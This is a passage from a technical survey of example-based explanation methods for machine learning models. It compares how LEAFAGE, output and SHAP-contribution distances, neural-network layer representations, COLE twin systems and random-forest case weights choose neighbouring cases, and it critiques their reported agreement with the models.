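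However, the line at the boundary describes what separates the query from the nearest different decision, whereas Nugent and Cunningham's line describes what would change the output at the query itself. For an applicant far from the boundary, the two lines can give different weights and so different neighbours.

### LEAFAGE

LEAFAGE began in Adhikari's (2018) master's thesis, *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models*. The thesis accepts the argument for sampling at the boundary but rejects the search with growing spheres. A sphere's volume rises exponentially with the number of features, so a random search is unlikely to find the closest boundary point when there are many features. LEAFAGE uses stored cases instead, which also avoids LIME's artificial inputs. LIME draws each feature from a separate bell-shaped distribution, so its inputs may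 be unrealistic.

The procedure starts by running the model on every case in the training data. It then finds the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest case with a different model output from the query's, and assumes that it lies near the boundary. For the loan applicant this is B. Around that case it collects the closest real cases with each output, in equal numbers. The number per output is a small multiple of the number of features. With a multiple of ten and two features, that makes 20 cases for which the model predicts default and 20 for which it predicts repayment. A linear classifier fitted to these 40 supplies a vector of coefficients w. LEAFAGE then ranks every case t by its dissimilarity to the query z:

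b(t) = |w·t − w·z| × d(t, z)

The first factor is the difference between the linear model's scores for the two inputs. The second is the ordinary distance between them, which Adhikari and colleagues include because the linear model holds only near the query and so is more likely to hold for closer cases. The user sees the five most similar cases with the same model output as the query, the five most similar with a different output, and a chart of the features' importance.

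Unlike in a weighted distance, differences in separate features can cancel out in the first factor. Suppose the local model adds two percentage points for each thousand of debt and subtracts one for each thousand of income. A borrower with 10 thousand more debt and 20 thousand more income than the applicant gets the same score, so the first factor is zero. Nugent and Cunningham's distance would be greater than zero, because it squares the two differences before adding them.

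In the thesis, Adhikari added the two distances instead of multiplying them, with the first scaled up by the square root of the number of features. For the five borrowers, and a linear model that depends only on debt, the versions compare as follows:

| Case | Income | Debt | Plain distance | Coefficient-weighted | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 17 | 5.0 | 0.18 | 15 | 9.2 |
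| B | 46 | 12 | 10.0 | 0.48 | 80 | 21.3 |
| C | 28 | 25 | 13.0 | 0.30 | 65 | 20.1 |
| D | 25 | 20 | 15.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 15.0 |
| E | 48 | 5 | 17.0 | 0.90 | 255 | 38.2 |

The three model-based measures all select A, C and D, but the product puts D first and the sum puts A first. The product is zero for any borrower who owes exactly 20, whatever the value of the second factor, which should keep the neighbours close. Someone who owes 20 and earns 400 thousand would therefore tie with D as the most similar case, whereas under the sum they would score 360 and come last. However, doubling all the coefficients can change the sum's ranking, unless the analyst first scales them to a standard length, but not the product's.

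### What the LEAFAGE test measured

Adhikari and colleagues tested their linear models against LIME's on data about wines, breast tumours and banknotes, and on two overlapping clouds of artificial points. They split the three-class wine data into three yes-or-no problems, making six problems in all, and trained six classifiers on each, for 36 settings. Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis draw a straight boundary. The other three classifiers were a decision tree, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1.

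Earlier tests scored surrogates inside a sphere of fixed radius. Adhikari points out that if the model's decision boundary doesn't pass through the sphere, any linear surrogate whose boundary also misses it gets a perfect score, provided the query is on the correct side. The LEAFAGE test therefore widens the sphere around each query until it includes test cases with the opposite model output. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC) within the sphere, which is the probability that the linear surrogate ranks a randomly chosen case with one output above a randomly chosen case with the other. On a scale of 0 to 100, random guessing and predicting the same output for every case both score 50.

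Averaged over the six problems, the scores were:

| Classifier | LIME | LEAFAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Logistic regression | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Decision tree | 85.9 | 88.2 |
| Random forest | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 80.5 | 79.5 |

LIME was significantly better in 11 of the 18 settings with a straight boundary. This is unsurprising, since a straight boundary has the same direction everywhere and LIME's many samples from the whole space help to locate it. Adhikari and colleagues count LEAFAGE as better in five of the other 18 settings and conclude that it performs better overall on non-linear models. The evidence for this is weak, because LIME had the higher average in eight of those settings, LEAFAGE in seven, and three were tied. LEAFAGE's largest lead was 100 to 91.9, for a decision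 tree on one of the wine problems, and LIME's was 98.0 to 91.3, for the nearest-neighbour classifier on another.

One suggested reason LEAFAGE does better on non-linear models is that it is more local. This cannot explain its results on the wine problems, which make up half of the settings. The standard wine data set has 178 records and 13 features. At ten cases per feature, the procedure needs 130 cases with each output, but the whole training set has only roughly 125 records, so the line must have been fitted to all of the training data.

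The table also covers only the linear model, not the retrieved cases. With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour classifier outputs the recorded outcome of the nearest training case, so showing that case would match every decision. Yet both linear surrogates scored between 60 and 63 for this classifier on two of the wine problems. Conversely, a linear surrogate can fit well even when the retrieved cases are poor because no stored case is close. Testing the cases would require retrieving them under several distances and comparing their agreement with the model.

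Later work has mostly tried to improve the surrogate. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey LIME's many variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and still list fidelity and stability among its problems. *ABLE* (2025) fits its local model to pairs of artificial points on either side of the boundary. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples directly from a ball around the query and fits a line that can bend, which reduced the typical error by 32% on average compared with earlier methods. Any of these methods could supply feature weights for retrieval, although a bent line has different coefficients on each side of the bend, so the analyst would have to choose between them.

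In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) scored stored cases against a model's predictions and found that averaging the cases without adjusting them was among the least faithful methods tested.

### Comparing model outputs

Olsson and colleagues do without a surrogate. Their method needs a classifier that returns a probability for each class, and it treats two cases as similar when those probabilities are similar. They start from a principle of interchangeability: two cases are alike if removing one or the other from the case base would lead to the same probabilities. In a large case base, removing one case hardly changes the model. They therefore compare the current model's probabilities for the two cases, p and p′, and add up over the classes c:

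J = Σ (p_c − p′_c) · log(p_c / p′_c)

This quantity, the J-divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. It lacks some properties that make searching a large case base fast, so they also derive two simpler distances. One is the straight-line distance between the probabilities, and the other is the sum of the absolute differences between their logarithms.

The order of the neighbours can depend on whether the model's outputs are compared as probabilities or as logarithms of probabilities. Suppose the bank's model gives the applicant and D a default probability of 0.80, C 0.95 and A 0.58. In plain probabilities, C is closer to the applicant than A is (a difference of 0.15 against 0.22). In logarithms, A is closer, because C's probability of repayment is a quarter of the applicant's (0.05 against 0.20), while A's is about double (0.42).

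Neighbours chosen in this way nearly always have the same model output as the query, so if they vote with those outputs, the result will almost always match the model. This agreement follows from how they were chosen and is not evidence that they reveal anything about how the model works. The recorded outcomes are more informative. Olsson and colleagues use them to calculate what they call local accuracy, the share of the retrieved cases that the model classified correctly. The model was right about the applicant's neighbours C and D and wrong about A, so local accuracy is two thirds.

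Their experiment used records of more than 1,900 faulty steel plates, each with 27 features and one of seven types of fault. They deliberately used a weak model, a logistic regression that was right slightly more than 70% of the time. For one plate, the model gave its prediction a probability of 73.4%, but it had misclassified nine of the ten most similar plates, and this prediction was also wrong.

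One striking plate proves little, so they also measured how well local accuracy anticipates the model's mistakes in general. The measure is the mean squared difference between local accuracy and the result, which is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong:

| Distance used to find similar plates | Error on test data |
|---|---|
| Logarithms of probabilities | 0.166 |
| Probabilities | 0.173 |
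| J-divergence | 0.173 |
| Features, sum of absolute differences | 0.174 |
| Features, straight line | 0.176 |

Guessing 70% for every plate would give an error of about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so all five distances are of some use. But the best model-based distance improves on the plain ones by only about 0.01. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from checking the model's record on similar cases rather than from the choice of distance.

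Local accuracy should be measured on cases that the model has not memorised. A random forest often classifies nearly all of its training data correctly, so local accuracy measured on that data is close to 100% everywhere, even where the model predicts new cases poorly. The steel-plate model was about equally accurate on its training data and on new data, so it did not have this problem.

Researchers have also continued to study errors on nearby cases separately from work on explanation. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) derives an uncertainty score that rises when the model makes large errors on similar training cases, using a similarity measure that depends on the model. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) uses a simpler rule, labelling a weather forecast unreliable if the average error on the three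 closest training points is at least twice the 90th percentile of all training errors.

### Comparing contributions

Two applicants can have the same predicted probability of default for different reasons. Weerts and colleagues therefore compare applicants by how much each feature contributed to the model's score, measured with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP adds the features to the prediction in every possible order and averages the change from adding each one.

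Take a second bank whose model uses both income and debt. Its average output is 0.40. For one applicant the output is 0.70 with only the debt known, 0.45 with only the income known, and 0.80 with both. The contribution of debt is then

½ · (0.70 − 0.40) + ½ · (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.325

and that of income is 0.075. Together they account for the full 0.40 by which this applicant's output exceeds the average. Suppose another applicant also gets 0.80, with the contributions the other way round. The two are identical in their outputs but 0.35 apart in their contributions.

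Since contributions add up to the output, two outputs can differ by at most √m times the distance between their contributions, where m is the number of features. This is the same inequality given for a fitted line, but here it holds even if the model is not linear, as long as the contributions are exact. With two features and a margin of 0.30, every case whose contributions are within 0.30/√2 ≈ 0.21 of the query's gets the same decision as the query.

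The model reaches its predictions in similar ways for cases that are close in this sense. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, group cases by their contributions to separate those that got the same prediction for different reasons. In simulated data used in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), the members of one class fell into two such groups. A decision tree also produced many smaller groups, each corresponding to one leaf.

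Similar contributions can still come from quite different feature values, which may puzzle a user who sees only the values. Weerts and colleagues therefore also tested distances between feature values, weighted by the size of the contributions, either averaged over the training data or taken from the query alone. The version that uses only the query's contributions resembles Nugent and Cunningham's method, but it weights features by contribution rather than slope. An applicant with an average debt may get almost no contribution from debt, although a slightly larger debt would raise the output sharply. Weighting by contribution would then allow borrowers with very different debts to count as neighbours.

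They compared the distances using a simulated analyst on three public data sets and a Dutch bank's fraud records. A random forest raised alerts, and the simulated analyst judged each alert by the recorded outcomes of its nearest cases, giving closer cases more weight. They scored each distance by how well these judgements ranked true alerts above false ones, averaged over numbers of neighbours from 1 to 500.

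The distance between contributions did best on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, which covers customers leaving a company, plain feature values and the locally weighted version were better for retrieval. On census data, the simulated analyst did worse on average than the model's own confidence score and beat it only for a narrow range of neighbour counts. On the fraud records and one other data set, the analyst needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model, which counts against showing only one or two cases. The test scored judgements against recorded outcomes, so it does not show whether the cases found by contributions are more faithful to the model.

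Contributions are also less definite than the formula suggests. Exact values usually take too many queries to compute, so software estimates them from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that the explanation of a single credit refusal varied substantially between runs of the same procedure. Much of the disagreement was about which features ranked highest, and measures based on the size of the contributions could hide it. A distance also depends on size, so it may vary less between runs than a ranked list, but a rerun may still return different neighbours. Contributions also depend on the comparison group. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), the contribution of temperature to one prediction was positive relative to the whole population but negative relative to similar cases.

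*Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* (2023) defines closeness differently, arranging cases on a map so that those with similar local models are near each other. Two borrowers could then be neighbours because an extra thousand of debt would raise both their scores by the same amount, even if one is a safe customer and the other is not.

Plain distance is still used, sometimes for good reason. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a system that explains why a transaction got a different risk score from similar past ones. It retrieves the past transactions by straight-line distance over all the model's input features, put on a common scale, and deliberately excludes the model's outputs and SHAP values. A language model then explains the gap in scores from the differences in features and contributions. A distance based on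 outputs or contributions would favour transactions with nearly the same score, leaving little gap to explain.

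## How are neighbours chosen from inside a neural network?

The engineers who built the bank's network can record the numbers that each layer computes for the new applicant and for every stored case, then look for stored cases whose numbers are similar to the applicant's. Caruana and colleagues did this in 1999 with a network that had one hidden layer. Modern networks can have hundreds of hidden layers, and the nearest cases may change from one layer to the next.

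### Representations

An input's representation at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer computes for that input. In an image network, the early layers typically respond to colours and simple shapes, later layers combine these into parts of objects, and the last layer gives a score for each class.

Suppose the bank's network has two layers. The first computes two numbers, debt + income and 100 + debt − income. The second adds them, which gives 100 + 2 × debt, and the network predicts default if the result is at least 132, which happens when debt is at least 16. Income affects the numbers in the first layer but cancels out in the second. The applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, has the values (60, 80) in the first layer and 140 in the second.

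| Case | Recorded outcome | First layer | Distance | Second layer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | (61, 73) | 7.1 | 134 | 6 |
| B | repaid | (58, 66) | 14.1 | 124 | 16 |
| C | defaulted | (53, 97) | 18.4 | 150 | 10 |
| D | defaulted | (45, 95) | 21.2 | 140 | 0 |
| E | repaid | (53, 57) | 24.0 | 110 | 30 |

In the first layer, the three nearest cases are A, B and C, the same as under the plain distance, and a vote over their recorded outcomes gives repayment. In the second layer, the nearest cases are D, A and C, and the vote gives default, which matches the network's prediction.

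Two inputs with the same representation at some layer must get the same output, because the later layers receive only those numbers. If the representations are only similar, the Lipschitz guarantee applies, where L is now the most the remaining layers can change the output per unit of distance. But L may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) cites an analysis suggesting that each layer of a network has a large Lipschitz constant, so two images can be close at one layer and still end up in different classes.

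### From all layers to one

Papernot and McDaniel searched every layer instead of choosing one. For each layer, their method finds the 75 training images whose representations are closest to the query's. It then counts the neighbours, across all layers, whose label differs from a candidate class. To judge whether this count is unusually high, the method compares it with the counts for held-out images and their correct labels.

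For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. Suppose ten of them are not labelled "7", and 600 of 750 held-out images have at least ten contradicting neighbours. The class "7" then scores 600/750 = 0.80. The method predicts the class with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility. Low credibility is a sign that the training data do not support the prediction, perhaps because someone has altered the image to fool the network.

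Most later work uses a single layer. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested which one gives neighbours that best match the network. They took 1,000 test images from each of two standard collections, with equal numbers from each class. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For each test image they found the single nearest training image at several layers, using cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. The scores are the share of test images for which the neighbour's label equalled the network's prediction:

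| Position in the network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.962 | 0.328 |
| After the last convolutional layers | 0.983 | 0.756 |
| Next position tested | 0.995 | 0.877 |
| Last layer | 0.998 | 0.881 |

Agreement increases with depth in both networks. The choice of layer hardly matters for MNIST, where even the first layer gives 96% agreement, but on CIFAR-10 first-layer neighbours disagree with the network about two times in three. Yadav and Chaudhuri conclude that the last layer is best, but on CIFAR-10 it beats the previous position by only four images in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

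The last layer of a standard classifier produces the class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Searching for neighbours in that layer is nearly the same as comparing model outputs, as Olsson and colleagues did, so we should expect high agreement. The agreement of only 88% on CIFAR-10 is more surprising. One possible reason is that the neighbours vote with their recorded labels, which differ from the network's predictions for any training image it misclassifies.

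### Equal accuracy and equal decisions

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, seem at first to contradict this result. Their method, EBE-DNN, uses the representations in one layer of a trained network to find the k nearest training images by cosine similarity, then predicts their most common label. They tried all 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a widely used image network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the middle layers gave the most accurate predictions. On CIFAR-10, predictions from layers 16 and 19 were nearly as accurate as the network's own, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours included images from several other classes. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the layer.

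The drop at layer 15 may be related to the way ResNet18 adds the outputs of some layers to numbers carried forward from earlier ones. The output of one convolutional layer can therefore be only part of what the network passes on. Whatever the cause, an analyst cannot assume that two adjacent layers will give equally good neighbours.

Dong and colleagues also show how the neighbours of one photograph, a blue car on a white background, change with depth. In the earliest layers, they are mostly images with similar colours and textures. In the middle layers, they are cars with similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. In the deepest layers, some look quite unlike the query and share little with it except wheels. A user might therefore find a middle layer's neighbours easier to relate to the query, even if those from a later layer matched the network more often.

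Yadav and Chaudhuri compare the neighbours with the network's predictions, while Dong and colleagues compare the neighbours' accuracy with the network's. The neighbours can be as accurate as the network and still make different decisions. If each classifies 90 of 100 images correctly but they make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 20 of the 100. In several of Dong and colleagues' tests the neighbours were more accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on some images.

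Accuracy does set a minimum for agreement, because two classifiers must agree whenever both are right:

agreement ≥ 1 − (network's error rate + neighbours' error rate)

Applied to Papernot and McDaniel's results, assuming that they scored both classifiers on the same images, this gives:

| Data set | Network's accuracy | Deep k-nearest neighbours' accuracy | Minimum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
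| House numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% | 81.5% |
| Traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

Two classifiers that are almost always right must also nearly always agree. On the house numbers, however, they could disagree on almost one image in five, given their accuracies. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and people are especially likely to want an explanation for the network's mistakes.

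Dong and colleagues present the neighbours as an example attribution in which each of the k training images has a weight of 1/k. These weights describe the neighbour vote exactly. Whether they also describe ResNet18's prediction depends on how often the vote and the prediction agree, which a comparison of accuracy does not establish.

### Twin systems

In a twin system, the network makes the predictions and the case-based system beside it only explains them. Keane and Kenny's definition therefore excludes systems such as EBE-DNN, in which the network only supplies features and a nearest-neighbour classifier makes the prediction. The link between the twins is usually a set of feature weights taken from the network. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) later widened the link to include other information, such as the network's predictions.

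Keane and Kenny list several conditions for a twin system to succeed. The network must be reasonably accurate, the weights must match what it computes, and the user must know enough about the subject to see how the neighbours relate to the query. Whether the weights match depends on the method used to extract them, and researchers have proposed many.

Global methods use the same feature weights for every query. The sensitivity method, which Shin and colleagues used, sets a feature to zero in each training case and averages the change in the network's output. The perturbation method instead shifts the feature up and down, by 20% in the experiments below. The connection-weights method multiplies the network's internal weights along each path from a feature to the output and adds the products, keeping their signs.

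Local methods allow a feature to matter more for some inputs than for others. Nugent and Cunningham's method is local because it fits a new line around each query. Park and colleagues, from the same Korean group as Shin, found in 2004 that local weights worked much better than global ones. But they trained their network specifically to produce weights, so their method could not explain an ordinary network trained to make predictions.

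### COLE

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* introduced a method called COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations). It searches for cases in which the features contributed similar amounts to the network's output:

1. Run a stored case through the trained network and note the predicted class.
2. Divide the network's score for that class among the features, and store the resulting list of contributions. Repeat for every stored case.
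3. Do the same for the query.
4. Find the k cases whose contributions are closest to the query's, using ordinary straight-line distance.
5. Show the user the original cases, not their contributions. To measure agreement, let their recorded outcomes vote and compare the result with the model output.

For step 2, Kenny and Keane tried three existing techniques that work backwards from the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the units of one layer after another until it reaches the inputs. DeepLIFT similarly divides the difference between the score and the score for a reference input. Integrated gradients adds up the effect of each feature as the input moves gradually from a reference, such as a black image, to its actual values. All three need access to the network's internals, unlike the SHAP contributions that Weerts and colleagues used.

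In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Take the model f = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the query (1, 5), whose output is 3.5:

| Input | Values | Contributions | Output | Distance between values | Distance between contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 5) | (3, 0.5) | 3.5 | – | – |
| First case | (2, 5) | (6, 0.5) | 6.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Second case | (1, 9) | (3, 0.9) | 3.9 | 4 | 0.4 |

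The first case is nearer to the query by raw distance. But the model gives very little weight to the feature in which the second case differs from the query, so the second case is nearer by contributions and its output is much closer to the query's.

The limit given earlier for SHAP contributions applies here too. To see why, suppose each output equals a constant b plus the contributions of its m features, so that f(q) = b + Σ c_i(q) and f(x) = b + Σ c_i(x). The constant cancels when one output is subtracted from the other:

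|f(q) − f(x)| = |Σ (c_i(q) − c_i(x))| ≤ Σ |c_i(q) − c_i(x)| ≤ √m · d(c(q), c(x))

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel, so ignoring their signs can't make the total smaller. The second holds because, for a fixed straight-line distance d between the two lists of contributions, the sum of the absolute differences is largest when all m are equal. Each is then d/√m, so they sum to √m · d. In the example, the second case is 0.4 away, so its output can differ from the query's by at most √2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57. The actual difference is 0.4.

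The limit holds only if the contributions add up to the output, as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are designed to ensure. It also becomes loose when there are many features. With 1,000 features, the outputs can differ by up to about 32 times the distance.

For a linear model, comparing contributions is the same as multiplying each difference in values by the feature's weight, so COLE and Nugent and Cunningham's method would choose the same neighbours. They differ when the effect of a feature changes from one input to another. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the probability of default for each thousand of debt up to 30 thousand, and nothing after that. An applicant who owes 35 thousand is on the flat part, so a line fitted there gives debt a weight of zero and treats a borrower who owes 5 thousand as no different on debt. But debt contributes 0.60 to the applicant's output and 0.10 to the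 borrower's, measured from a debt of zero. COLE separates them because it uses each case's own contributions instead of applying the query's slopes to distant cases.

### The agreement experiments

Kenny and Keane first tested seven ways of weighting features on tabular data. They trained networks with one hidden layer on seven data sets, covering board-game positions (Connect-4), thyroid disease, nursery-school applications, census income, credit default, bank marketing and breast cancer. They looked for data sets that had many features and on which an unweighted neighbour search was much less accurate than the network. They then removed every training case that the network misclassified, retrieved between one and ten neighbours for each test case, and counted how often the neighbours' vote matched the network's prediction.

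The first column of results is the reported mean agreement. The other two average the reported scores separately for the three data sets with more than two classes and the four with two:

| Method | All seven | More than two classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.911 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Sensitivity (global) | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| Perturbation (global) | 0.949 | 0.926 | 0.966 |
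| Connection weights (global) | – | – | 0.954 |
| Local linear model | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.960 |
| COLE, relevance propagation | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| COLE, integrated gradients | 0.987 | 0.999 or more | 0.977 |
| COLE, DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 0.999 or more | 0.983 |

The local linear model is Nugent and Cunningham's method, which Kenny and Keane implemented with LIME's software. Its mean of 0.933 is lower than that of every global method. The comparison with connection weights, which have a mean of 0.954, is unfair because Kenny and Keane could apply them only to the four two-class data sets, where the local linear model scores slightly higher. But the local linear model also scores below sensitivity and perturbation over all seven data sets, mostly because of the nursery and Connect-4 data, where all the features are categorical. So the results show an advantage for contributions, but not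 a general advantage for local weights over global ones.

Weights from the network can also make the match worse. On the breast cancer data, agreement was 0.895 without weights and 0.877 with sensitivity weights.

Some of the differences also amount to only a few test cases. The test sets contained between 10% and 33% of each data set. The standard breast cancer data set has 569 records, and the reported scores fit a test set of 57. If so, the gap between DeepLIFT's score of 0.983 and the unweighted search's 0.895 is five tumours. Kenny and Keane also chose splits that were difficult for the unweighted search and did not repeat the tests over different splits, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other data.

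The second experiment used images. Here the unweighted search compared activations, the numbers that make up the representation, while COLE compared the contributions of those same numbers to the predicted class. Both retrieved a single neighbour:

| Data set and representation | Activations | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 128 values | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 128 values | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
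| CIFAR-10, 128 values | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 values | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, large pre-trained network | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |
| Mean | 0.849 | 0.996 |

In the last test, a 572-layer network trained on a different collection of images supplied the features, and a small network learned to classify them. Preparing the contributions on a laptop took about 40 seconds for the 67,557 Connect-4 positions and just under two hours for the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, which had 1,000 values each.

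Kenny and Keane also give examples of what a user would see. In one, the network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest cases are all labelled 0 but look like 6s, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

### How much agreement is built in

These scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the design removes training cases that the network misclassified. Every remaining case has a recorded outcome that matches the network's output, which rules out neighbours that contradict the network because it misclassified them. In the loan example, this would remove borrower A, who repaid although the model predicts default.

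Kenny and Keane left out the misclassified cases to get a clean comparison of the weights. They report in a footnote that when they included these cases in both experiments, agreement was lower but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. This supports their choice of COLE over the alternatives, but it does not support using 0.990 as an estimate of how often neighbours would match a network in use. A bank that shows its officers real outcomes would presumably keep the cases its model got wrong, and there can be many of these, since models commonly misclassify around 15% of people on data such as census income.

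The other difficulty is that COLE uses the network's prediction to measure distance. With more than two classes, it calculates each input's contributions to the class that the network predicts for that input, so it might calculate the query's contributions to "dog" and a stored case's to "cat". The limit derived above then applies only to the difference between the query's dog score and the case's cat score, and those scores can be equal even though the decisions differ.

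A small example shows the effect. Suppose the last representation has two values, with weights of (3, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 3) for "dog". A query with the values (1.0, 1.1) scores 1.9 for cat and 2.3 for dog, so the network predicts dog. There are two stored cases:

| Case | Values | Predicted class | Distance between activations | Distance in COLE | Distance between contributions to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
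| F | (1.1, 1.0) | cat | 0.14 | 6.08 | 0.32 |
| G | (0.5, 2.0) | dog | 1.03 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

F is almost identical to the query but falls just on the other side of the boundary. COLE moves it far from the query, because F's contributions are computed with the cat weights and the query's with the dog weights. G becomes the nearest neighbour, and its label matches the network's prediction for the query. If contributions to "dog" are used for all three images, F is the nearest again, and its label doesn't match the prediction. In this example, the match comes entirely from using each image's own predicted class.

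Keane and colleagues acknowledge that using contributions finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query. They take this match as credible evidence that the neighbours capture the network's decision-making. The evidence is weak because, once the misclassified cases are removed, an analyst could pick cases at random from the query's predicted class and get an agreement of exactly 1. All five image tests have ten classes, so the mean agreement of 0.996 is barely informative about whether the contributions are right.

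The four two-class data sets are a better test because the network has a single output. Every contribution is to that output, so the limit on the difference applies directly. COLE with DeepLIFT scores 0.983 on them, compared with 0.966 for the best global weights and 0.947 without weights. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the image results. Because the contributions add up to the output, some agreement still follows from the definition, as it did when Olsson and colleagues compared outputs directly.

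A fairer multi-class test would calculate every stored case's contributions to the query's predicted class, and the limit would then apply to that class's score. Another useful test would search only among cases with the query's predicted class and compare how similarly the network treats the query and the cases each method finds. Agreement could not distinguish the methods in this second test, because they would all score 1.

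### Text classifiers and language models

Kenny and Keane's experiments do not include text. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) lists models that process sequences among the directions for future work. Other researchers have searched the representations of text models, but mostly to make predictions or to study the training data.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, adapted Papernot and McDaniel's method to text. They describe labelling each stored case with the network's own prediction, whereas Papernot and McDaniel used the recorded labels. Predictions are better for studying the network, but the published results again compare accuracy, not how often the neighbours agree with the network. On five text-classification tasks and with two kinds of network, replacing the network's final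 step with neighbours changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On a sixth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy went from 81.2% to 81.0%. With those accuracies, the two methods could agree on as few as 62% of cases.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, compute a separate representation for each word or word fragment, so the analyst has to choose a layer and also choose or combine positions. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) compared several options for BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformers. They obtained the best predictions from the last layer's representation of a special marker at the start of the text. Averaging each number in the representation across all positions, or taking its largest value, helped less.

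In one of their examples, the sentence "a man's feet are not touching the ground" follows from a description of a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, but BERT classified the pair as a contradiction. The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours and all had the label "contradiction", which suggests that BERT had learned to associate colours with that label. LIME also picked out the colour words when applied to this prediction. After further training on edited examples, BERT classified the pair correctly and the neighbours no longer had colours in common.

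Rajani and colleagues also use the neighbours' answer in place of the model's when the model's confidence is below a threshold. This changes the output only when the two answers differ, and then the neighbours that correct the model's answer cannot also show why the model gave it.

The same problem arises with newer models. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on the next-to-last layer of three larger transformers and tested them on detecting toxic statements and on the sentence-pair task. Accuracy was largely comparable to the transformers' own. On toxic statements, the nearest-neighbour classifier built on Flan-T5 matched that transformer's accuracy to two decimal places, but it found slightly more of the toxic statements, and a slightly larger share of the statements it flagged were harmless. The two classifiers therefore made different decisions on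 some statements. Su and colleagues say explicitly that the cases explain the nearest-neighbour classifier and that they are not trying to approximate the original model.

They also tried four large language models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Mistral. When the models had not been trained on the task, neighbours in their representations were much more accurate than the models' own answers, so the two often disagreed. A language model's representation can evidently contain information that separates toxic from harmless statements without the model using it when it answers. Neighbours found there may therefore be poor evidence about why the model answered as it did, even if they are good evidence about the statement.

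There is little evidence on agreement for transformers, and recent work has added little. Dong and colleagues' 2025 tests used an older type of image network and measured accuracy rather than agreement. To explain a language model's decisions with stored cases, an analyst would have to measure agreement for that model and task, layer by layer, as Yadav and Chaudhuri did for images.

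## When do stored cases reproduce a prediction exactly?

Some models compute a prediction as a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes of stored cases. The explanation can then list those cases with their outcomes and weights, and readers can calculate the model's exact output from the list.

An example attribution is a set of weights on the training cases for which this works:

f(q) = Σ w_i(q) · y_i

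Here y_i is the recorded outcome of case i, and w_i(q) is its weight for the query q. Dong and colleagues contrast this weighting of cases with feature attribution, used by SHAP, which divides the prediction among features. The simplest example of case weighting is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each neighbour a weight of 1/k and every other case zero. Ordinary linear regression also has exact weights on its training cases, as Geertsema and Lu (2023) point out in *AXIL*, although few people would call it a case-based method.

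### Random forests

A regression tree sends each input through a series of tests to a leaf and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees.

Suppose a forest of two trees estimates house prices. In the first tree, the query reaches a leaf that holds houses A and B, which sold for 10 and 20 (in tens of thousands). In the second, it reaches a leaf that holds B and C, and C sold for 40. (These houses have nothing to do with borrowers A, B and C.) The trees predict 15 and 30, so the forest predicts 22.5. Each tree divides a weight of 1 equally among the houses in its leaf, and the forest averages those weights:

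| House | Price | Weight in first tree | Weight in second tree | Weight in forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
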